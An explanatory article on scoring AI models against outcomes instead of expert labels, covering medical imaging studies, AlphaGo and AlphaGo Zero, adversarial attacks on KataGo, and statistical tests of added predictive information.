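# Training and testing AI on outcomes instead of expert judgments

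## Expert labels, outcome labels and what each can measure

To train a medical AI model, a developer collects a large set of X-rays, eye photographs or heart recordings, labels each one (as diseased or healthy, say, or with a grade of severity) and adjusts the model until its output matches the labels. The developer then tests the model by counting how often it labels new cases correctly. The label is often an expert read, meaning a specialist's grade or diagnosis of the image or recording. Other studies use an outcome label, which comes from what later happened to the patient or what the patient reported.

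The choice between expert labels and outcome labels matters most when a model might be better than the specialists. If a test scores agreement with a specialist, the model loses points on every case where it is right and the specialist is wrong. Chess and Go programs never had this problem, because the rules determine who won.

### Training and testing on expert reads

A study of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness, illustrates the usual procedure. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to grade the severity of the disease on a five-step scale from photographs of the back of the eye. The training set contained more than 1.6 million images from 238,610 people, each image graded by a human reader. For each image, the network output its confidence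 in each grade, and the training procedure adjusted the network's millions of parameters to bring that output closer to the human grade. The researchers used a second set of 3,737 images to choose settings such as image resolution. They ran the final test on 1,958 photographs from 998 patients who appeared in neither set.

Those last photographs are held-out data, which are cases kept out of training and used only for testing. Without them, a network could score well by memorising its training examples. A hospital with records of 1,000 patients might train a model on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. It has to split the data by patient, because otherwise a photograph of someone's left eye could be in the training set and one of their right eye in the test set.

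The reference standard is whatever a test counts as the right answer. Here it was the consensus of three retina specialists, who graded the images alone and then discussed their disagreements. Measured against their own consensus, the specialists each caught only 74% to 82% of the images with moderate or worse disease. The choice of reference also changed what the test could detect. When Krause and colleagues raised the image resolution, the model's AUC (explained below) for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus but barely changed against a simple majority vote.

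Few developers can afford to have three specialists discuss each image. In the protocol *AI-Based Algorithm to Detect Heart and Lung Disease*, the developers of a chest CT model plan to take both training and test labels from the on-call radiologist's routine reports. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), an account of one entry to a knee MRI competition, states that such a test measures how well the image model agrees with a language model's reading of the radiologist's report.

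### The agreement ceiling

Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, meaning the model is no more likely to be wrong where the expert is wrong. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of cases) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1, or 2%), since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. Graded against the expert's labels, the model therefore scores 74%. A model that copies all the expert's answers, including the mistakes, scores 100% but is right on only 80% of cases.

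| Model, scored against an expert who is right on 80% of cases | Agreement with the expert | Truly right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert | 100% | 80% |
| Never wrong | 80% | 100% |
| Right on 90%, independent errors | 74% | 90% |
| Right on 80%, independent errors | 68% | 80% |

If the model's errors are independent of the expert's, a higher agreement score goes with a better model, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether they are. For example, an expert might be right on 80% of cases and the model might agree with the expert on 74%. In each of the other 26%, exactly one of them is right. If it is always the expert, the model is right on only 54% of all cases. If the model is right on every case the expert gets wrong, its accuracy is 94%, with the same agreement score.

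This cap applies to testing, but a model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Who Said What* using handwritten digits, where the true answers are not in dispute. They replaced half of the training labels with wrong ones at random and trained a small network. It misclassified 2.29% of correctly labelled test digits, compared with 1.01% after training on clean labels. With 80% of the training labels wrong, the error rate was 8.23%. If half of the test labels had also been wrong, the first network would have appeared to be wrong about half the time.

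Random errors in expert labels average out over thousands of examples, but a network can learn errors that follow a pattern. If specialists regularly overlook small lesions in a certain place, a network trained on their labels will tend to overlook them too. In *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a commentary on diagnosing endometriosis, Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that when the labeller makes an error, so will the tool. That is too strong for random errors, but it is a fair warning about errors that specialists share.

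Dentistry has unusually good figures on one such blind spot. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root, and dentists look for it on X-rays. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, cite work on human cadavers in which readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed. They then ask what a reported sensitivity of 90% would mean if the model simply behaved as its labels do. (Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or model catches; specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears.) The model catches 90% of the 27% that the reader saw, plus the few it flags by false alarm among the 73% that the reader missed. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, this gives

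0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26.

A reported figure of 90% would then mean that the model found about a quarter of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary rightly call this a scenario and not a correction, because a model that picked up faint signs the readers ignored would do better, and a test against those same readers could not reveal it. Of the 44 dental AI studies they identified, 33 used a human reading of the same image the model saw as the reference, and for one more they could not tell what the reference was. Cancer imaging looks better, since *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* counted 93 studies out of 186 that used tissue samples, follow-up or a definitive scan as the reference.

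Adding more experts can make it possible to show that a model is more accurate than the average expert, even without knowing the true answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove two bounds for this in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*. For a large panel, the average member's accuracy is at most the square root of the average rate at which two members agree, if one member being right never makes another less likely to be right. The model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the panel's combined label if, when that label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If the model's lower bound exceeds the panel's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average member.

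If experts are each right on 80% of cases and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 68%, and the square root of 0.68 is about 0.82. The majority of a large panel of these experts is nearly always right, so a model with 90% accuracy agrees with it on close to 90% of cases and passes, because that is above 82%. The test depends on the condition about the panel's mistakes, which on a yes-or-no question requires the model to be right on more than half of the cases the majority gets wrong. A model that has learned to imitate specialists who all miss the same lesion won't meet that condition. Xu and colleagues applied the method to language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, where shared errors are probably less of a worry than with X-rays that don't show the disease.

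Panels also help least on the hard cases. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored three radiologists and several general-purpose AI models on 500 chest X-rays, taking the majority view of five other radiologists as the right answer. When the five were unanimous, the three matched them 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the three matched the majority 63% of the time, not far above a coin toss. On spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists led OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by 98% to 72% in unanimous cases but by only 67% to 60% in split ones. Agreement with the panel is therefore nearly uninformative in the cases where specialists disagree, which is where a better model would have the most to add.

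Statistical methods exist to correct for an imperfect reference, but those compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* require the reference's accuracy as an input and assume that its errors are independent of the model's. When the model learned from the same kind of reads, it isn't safe to assume that the reference's accuracy is known or that the errors are independent.

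### Comparing both with a third thing

The alternative is to score both the model and the experts against an outcome that neither produced. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021) did this for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers trained a model on the records of 1,244 emergency patients at a Dutch hospital and tested it on 100 others. Four physicians reviewed the same 100 cases in a simulated health record and predicted who would die within 31 days. Thirteen patients had died. The model identified 92% of the deaths and the physicians 72%, at a similar specificity (78% and 74%). Thirteen deaths is a small sample for ranking the model against the physicians, and the physicians worked from files without seeing the patients. Still, the design allowed either to come out ahead.

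Outcome labels differ in who or what records them:

- Patient reports come from the patients themselves, who fill in a questionnaire about pain, daily functioning or quality of life. Researchers have trained a model on knee X-rays with the patients' own pain scores as labels.
- Later events, such as a heart attack, a return to hospital or a failed treatment, reach the data through clinicians' notes and hospitals' billing codes. Two of the 44 dental studies used labels of this kind: how the treatment had turned out three or nine years on.
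- Death comes from hospital records, as in the sepsis study, or from a civil registry. The fact and the date leave little room for opinion. The cause on a death certificate is a doctor's judgement.
- The result of a game follows from the rules, and an arbiter or the program that runs the board writes it down. Nobody has to judge whether the moves were good.

Only the game result is nearly free of error. The medical outcomes can be badly measured, altered by treatment or missing. They may also measure something other than what the doctor wanted to know. Deslandes and colleagues consider labelling endometriosis scans by whether symptoms later improved, but point out that symptoms don't correspond to the severity of the disease.

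### AUC, R² and calibration

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, most studies report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it. Suppose two patients who died had risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. In the sepsis study, the model's AUC was 0.85 and the physicians' was 0.74, with P values for the difference from 0.032 to 0.189, so chance may explain at least part of the gap.

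R² is a similar measure for outcomes on a scale, such as pain. It is the share of the variation in the outcome that a predictor accounts for. If four patients report pain of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 20. If a model predicts 4, 4, 6 and 6, its squared errors add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. A model that predicted 5 for everybody would have an R² of 0.

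Calibration is the match between predicted and observed rates of the outcome. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death and 20 of them die, it is well calibrated for that group. If only 10 die, the model's estimate was twice the observed rate. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every score would leave AUC unchanged, but a doctor who treats everyone above a 15% risk would then treat fewer patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUC together with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness, and notes that studies report calibration less often than they report how well a model ranks patients.

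### Three claims that need separate evidence

The first claim is that the model predicts the outcome. Held-out data with outcome labels can establish it, at least for patients like those in the data.

The second is that the model assesses the disease better than the expert does, which good prediction doesn't establish. People die for many reasons that no image shows, and a model can detect signs of those. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital without any scans, using only administrative data: demographic details, information available at admission and the first day's charges. The comparison can also be unfair to the expert, whose grade may be meant to describe joint damage, not to forecast pain. Studies of this question therefore test whether the model's score still adds predictive information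 once the expert's grade is known. Even if it does, that result doesn't show what the model has detected.

A test of how well a system detects disease needs an independent view of the disease. In Alkhattab and Bokhary's review, one commercial dental system had a sensitivity of 92.3% when judged against two people reading the same X-rays. When judged against CT scans, which two specialists read without knowing the system's output, a product of the same family caught 47.9% of affected teeth, while clinicians caught 65.3%. The two evaluations also differ in size and patients, so the drop from 92.3% has more than one possible cause. Those differences can't explain why the software did worse than clinicians, because that comparison comes from a single evaluation.

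The third claim is that acting on the model's output helps patients. An accurate forecast of a death that no treatment could prevent helps nobody, and a useful warning can fail because no one responds to it. Testing the claim directly requires a trial that compares patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. Such trials are rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Their search relied partly on links in the agency's summaries, so it may have missed some trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and in three it was an outcome such as survival, serious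 illness or the ability to function.

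## Chess and Go: programs scored by who wins

Scoring by outcomes works best in chess and Go because the result is known at the end of each game, whereas a medical trial can take years to show whether a program's advice helps anyone. Most of the research discussed here concerns Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

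### Why a game result is a clean label

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi. It learned from the result of each game, which the rules determine exactly and which was scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. A program that plays better than its makers can show this by winning, whatever anyone thinks of its moves.

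Game results also come quickly and are easy to produce in large numbers. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. The sepsis study, by contrast, included only 13 deaths. Forecasts of public events can also be scored against what happened, but nobody can repeat the events. Every game leaves a complete record, whereas a hospital often never learns what happened to a patient who moved away.

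Programs can play each other many times, so researchers can tell real improvement from luck. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of the 400 games between them. Two equally strong players would win about 200 games each, with a standard deviation of 10, so a version that was no better would pass only about 2% of the time.

Even in Go, an exact result depends on the choice of rules. Human players usually stop before settling every boundary on the board, and their scoring conventions leave the winner unclear if a program stops too soon. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position, and used Chinese rules for its matches.

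### Elo ratings

A 90% win rate means little without knowing who the opponents were. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, puts players on a common scale on which the gap between two ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

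In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero earned a rating of 5,185 and an earlier program, AlphaGo Master, earned 4,858. The 327-point gap gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 0.87 per game. The two programs then played a 100-game match with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11, close to the expected 87 wins.

In the simplest version of the system, a player's rating changes after each game by a constant, say 20, multiplied by the difference between the actual and the expected score. AlphaGo Zero would gain 2.6 points for beating AlphaGo Master and lose 17.4 for losing to it.

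When programs play only related programs, their ratings come out unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included earlier matches against human professionals in the calculation. The rating formula assumes that one number can describe a player's strength, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often.

### AlphaGo: expert moves first, then results

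DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on expert labels and then on outcome labels, so its development offers a direct comparison of the two. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted the human's move in 57.0% of held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other research group.

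They then copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. If the copy won, training made each move it had played in that game slightly more likely in similar positions, and if it lost, slightly less likely. This is a crude signal, since players make bad moves in games they win, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins. The retrained copy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. The two had the same structure and neither looked ahead, so the difference came from the extra training on results. The copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained only to imitate.

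Another network learned to estimate from a position which player would win. At first, it was trained on many positions from each game. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. The researchers then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself, and the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing.

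During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. The search favoured moves that had led to good positions so far, and gave a bonus to moves that it had seldom tried and that the imitation network rated as likely. The imitation network worked better for this purpose than the stronger copy trained on results. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a range of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on a single best one. Expert moves were therefore still useful for choosing which moves to examine, although results were a better guide to which moves were good.

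### Move 37

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's) on the fifth line from the edge, further in than professionals would normally play it. The move startled the commentators, some of whom at first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

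The design of the search allowed such a choice. A move that the imitation network rates as unlikely gets a smaller bonus, but the search can still select it if the positions that follow look good enough.

A test that scored moves by agreement with professionals would probably have marked move 37 as an error. The result contradicted the experts' judgment of who was winning, but it is weaker evidence about the move itself, because researchers can't tell from one win which of the game's many moves decided it. To grade the move, they would have to play many games from the same position, some with move 37 and some with the move that professionals preferred. Repeating a position this way is practical with a Go program but not with a patient.

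### AlphaGo Zero: results alone

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its network began with random settings and produced two outputs for any position: a set of move probabilities, p, and a value, v, between −1 and 1, estimating the result for the player about to move. In each position of a game against itself, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which turned the network's outputs into better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the rules supplied the result, z, which was +1 or −1. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

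(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. If the value was 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the player won, it is only 0.16. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The labels for moves therefore came from the program's own search, which relied on values fitted to results, and each improvement in the network gave the next round a stronger search to learn from.

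To compare this with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves in the KGS games, and tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves and AlphaGo Zero's predicted 49.0%. Choosing between them by agreement with professionals would have meant picking the weaker player, because AlphaGo Zero, within its first 24 hours of training, was already beating the human-trained player.

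The paper is inconsistent about whether the network trained on human games was also better at predicting who won the professionals' games. According to the main text it was, but in one table AlphaGo Zero has the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that programs that learn by reinforcement, meaning from the results of their own actions, "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The programs differed in more than their labels, so the 100–0 score is not a clean test of that claim. In a separate experiment, a newer network design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the move and value networks added around 600 more. The comparison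 with the human-trained network is better evidence because both networks had the same design. However, the KGS games were played by amateurs, and a network trained on professional games might have done better.

A program that starts from human moves can still surpass human players. AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from game results, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online.

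A program can be strong overall and still lack something that a beginner knows. As AlphaGo Zero trained, its games came to include standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later new variants that it preferred to them. (Researchers have since taught chess concepts from AlphaZero to grandmasters.) But only late in training could AlphaGo Zero handle ladders, capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

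### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that learns Go by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Its strength depends on how far it searches before each move, measured in visits (roughly, the number of positions it examines). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. During training, the adversary could use the outputs of KataGo's network for any position but not the network's internal settings.

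Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left stones scattered in territory that KataGo had nearly secured, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed as well. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

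Training against the patched program produced a more serious attack. The new adversary draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of a losing game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

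Human amateurs beat this adversary, yet its 97.3% score against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. A single rating scale therefore can't describe how all three players perform against each other.

People can also use the attack themselves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS without any computer help. He won even after giving it the huge advantage of nine free stones at the start. Other players have beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

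### Why average results missed the weakness

KataGo had been public since 2019, and the version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on more than 50 million games. Games in which a captured ring of stones led to a loss were too rare for KataGo to learn from, though the rules would have scored them correctly.

A program's overall win rate weights each kind of position by how often it comes up. Suppose a ring appears in one ordinary game in 100,000 and the program always loses when it does. Those losses lower its win rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, and a test of 1,000 games has only a 1% chance of including one. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can create a ring in almost every game, so a win rate that is accurate for ordinary opponents doesn't predict the program's results against this one.

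Self-play may make such gaps more likely. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) suggests that a program may have little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions when its only opponent has the same strength and reasoning. If both sides misjudge rings, neither is likely to set the trap or exploit the mistake.

Cases that are rare at one hospital can be common at another with a different mix of diseases, even though patients don't set traps for a diagnostic model. A good average at the first hospital wouldn't show how the model handles those cases.

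### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the ring attack.

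Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks, which had more than twice as much of this defensive training, and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which doesn't. They wanted to find out whether the convolutional design had caused the trouble with large rings.

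| Program under attack | Visits per move | Win rate of a ring attack trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another attack on the December 2023 network doesn't use a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but fewer when KataGo searched further.

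The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. A fresh adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to block known ones. Still, none of the three defences held against newly trained adversaries. The latest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so these results don't show how well newer versions would hold up. Tseng and colleagues think a full defence may be possible with a much larger collection of attacks to train on, or with training methods that discover such strategies automatically.

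## Testing whether a model knows something the expert's grade does not

In medicine, a model can be less accurate than a radiologist overall and still pick up signs that the radiologist overlooked. Comparing the model's accuracy with the experts', as the sepsis study did, doesn't show this. Researchers therefore also test for added information, which is how much the model's score improves a prediction that already uses the expert's grade.

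Suppose 200 patients all have grade 2 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which radiologists use to grade osteoarthritis of the knee on X-rays from 0 to 4. If the patients with higher model scores report more pain than the others, the score contains information about pain that the grade lacks. If pain is unrelated to the score within every grade, the score adds no information about pain beyond the grade, however well it predicts pain overall. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) describes this as a test of conditional independence, which checks whether the model's score and the outcome are unrelated among patients with the same expert grade.

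### Two regressions

Few studies have enough patients to examine each grade separately, so researchers pool the grades by fitting two regressions:

Y = a_E + error

Y = a_E + b · M + error

The term a_E is a separate number for each grade, so the first regression predicts the average outcome of patients with that grade. In the second, the prediction can also rise or fall with the model's score. The two regressions are nested, because setting b to zero turns the second into the first. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the same comparison can be made with logistic regression. The model's scores must come from held-out patients.

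Entering the grade as a number from 0 to 4 would assume that each step up the scale adds the same amount of pain. Suppose the five grades are equally common and their average pain scores are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 7. The best straight line predicts 1.0 for grade 0 and 5.8 for grade 4, which is too low at both ends. A model that only worked out the grade from the X-ray and reported that grade's average pain would correct those errors, so it would appear to add information beyond the grade. Fitting a separate number for each grade removes this false gain.

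The second regression always fits the patients used to fit it at least as well as the first, even if M is random noise. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes under a fitted regression, and the test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If M is useless and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. Log-likelihoods of −310 and −306.5, for example, give a statistic of 7 and a P value of about 0.008.

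The likelihood-ratio test gives too many false positives in small samples. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated adding a useless marker to 15 existing ones. The test gave a false positive in 10.3% of trials with 90 patients, compared with 5.5% with 960 patients.

### How large is the gain?

With enough patients, even a trivial improvement is statistically significant. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) treats the likelihood-ratio test as the first test a new marker should pass, but warns that the improvement may be small or confined to a few patients. To measure the improvement, researchers can fit both regressions on one group of patients and compare their predictions on another. They can report the rise in R² for an outcome on a scale, such as pain, and the rise in AUC or the fall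 in log loss for a yes-or-no outcome. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a regression gave to what happened. If a patient died, a regression that gave a 20% risk of death has a loss of 1.61 for that patient, and one that gave 40% has a loss of 0.92.

AUC often barely changes when a useful predictor is added, because it depends only on how patients rank. Gallina and colleagues found that body mass index helped to predict high-grade prostate cancer in a regression (P = 0.001), but adding it raised the AUC only from 0.718 to 0.725 (P = 0.6 for the increase). Vickers and colleagues, who cite this result, simulated studies of 500 patients in which the new marker did carry some information. In one typical setting, the likelihood-ratio test detected that information 60% of the time, while DeLong's test, the standard way to compare two AUCs, detected it only 12% of the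 time.

Chen and colleagues replied that this was a misuse of DeLong's test, which is meant for comparing two finished models on patients whose data were not used to fit either one. Vickers and colleagues had fitted and tested their regressions on the same patients. When Chen and colleagues simulated the test as intended, its false-positive rate was close to the expected 5%. The dispute matters less for a study that uses the likelihood-ratio test to determine whether M adds anything and the change in AUC on held-out patients to measure how much it adds.

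### Why the net reclassification index can mislead

Because AUC moves so little, many medical researchers adopted the net reclassification index (NRI). Its simplest form is based on whether each patient's predicted risk goes up or down when the new score is added to the regression. Among patients who had the event, researchers take the share whose risk went up minus the share whose risk went down. Among those who didn't, they take the share whose risk went down minus the share whose risk went up. The NRI is the sum of these two differences.

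A new model can get a high net reclassification improvement (NRI) just by making the old model's predictions more extreme. Suppose 100 patients have a true risk of 30% and another 100 have a true risk of 10%, and the old model gives exactly those figures. The new model uses no new information but gives 35% and 5%, so every high-risk patient moves up and every low-risk patient moves down. Of the 40 patients who had the event, 30 moved up and 10 moved down, a net 20 out of 40, which adds 0.5 to the NRI. Of the 160 who didn't, 90 moved down and 70 moved up, a net 20 out of 160, which adds 0.125. The NRI is therefore 0.625, although the ranking of patients is unchanged and the predictions are less accurate.

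The net reclassification index (NRI) can show a significant improvement from adding useless markers to a model, even on held-out data. In *Net Reclassification Index* (2013), Pepe, Janes and colleagues simulated 10,000 people and added four noise markers to a model of heart risk. They fitted the models on 419 people and tested them on the other 9,581. The AUC fell by 0.012, as it should when noise is added, but the NRI was 0.129 (P < 0.001). In 100 repetitions, the NRI was significantly positive in 62 of the test sets, while the change in AUC was significantly positive in none.

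Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, recommend the ordinary regression test to check whether a marker adds anything, and net benefit as the best single measure of how much it adds. Net benefit counts the patients correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty for each one treated needlessly. To show how the penalty is set, Cook gives the example of starting statins at a 7.5% risk of heart disease. That threshold implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who didn't need it, so each needless treatment subtracts a twelfth of a point.

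### Does the expert add to the model?

Researchers can run the same test in reverse by predicting Y from M alone and then from M and E together. The expert's grade can improve the prediction even if it is less accurate than the model's score. If M adds to E but E adds nothing to M, the model's score already contains the grade's information about the outcome. If each adds to the other, combining them should predict the outcome better than using either alone.

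Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a version that needs no regression. It tests whether doctors' decisions contain information about the outcome that is missing from a given set of inputs:

1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions, so that each gets the one the doctors made for the other. Count the errors again.
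4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions have fewer errors than the real ones, counting half of the ties. That share is, in effect, the P value.

If the doctors use nothing beyond the inputs, chance determines which of two patients with identical inputs they admit, and swapping the two decisions should help as often as it hurts. Suppose they admit Ann and send home Bea, whose inputs are the same, and Ann needs an urgent procedure while Bea recovers. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. Pairs with the same decision or the same outcome don't affect the result, because swapping their decisions leaves the number of errors unchanged.

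### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit. For this decision, guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and fainting. A patient who scores 0 or 1 can usually go home. The researchers recorded an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

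| Rule for admission | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The simple score is more accurate than the doctors, but comparing them on accuracy alone is unfair because the doctors were trying not to send home anyone in danger. The most accurate rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome.

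The swap test avoids this problem because any swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one missed case and one needless admission together, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other. Among 100 pairs of patients with identical inputs, 5 swaps would have increased the doctors' errors and 1 would have reduced them (P = 0.061). Among 1,000 pairs, the counts were 42 and 2 (P < 0.001), so the doctors were probably using information outside the nine inputs. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

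No algorithm using only those nine inputs could recover that information, but one that also had the medication list might. The result is also based on 44 pairs in 1,000, so it is stronger evidence that the doctors add some information than that they add a lot.

Another weakness is that admission itself could make an adverse outcome more likely to appear in the data. A patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure, which counts as an adverse outcome, while an identical patient at home counts only after dying or being readmitted. Alur and colleagues argue that this bias is much reduced here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. This bias could still explain some of the 42 pairs.

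The swap test also works in the other direction. Researchers could pair patients with the same expert grade and swap their model scores. This would show whether M adds to E, and researchers would not have to assume any particular shape for the relationship. Exact matches would be easy to find because most grading scales have only a few levels.

### When no two patients are alike

No two X-rays are identical, so matching patients on the images doesn't work. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of patients that a chosen class of models can't tell apart. Within such a group, the output of every model in the class has almost no covariance with the outcome, meaning the two don't rise and fall together. They then check whether the expert's read covaries with the outcome.

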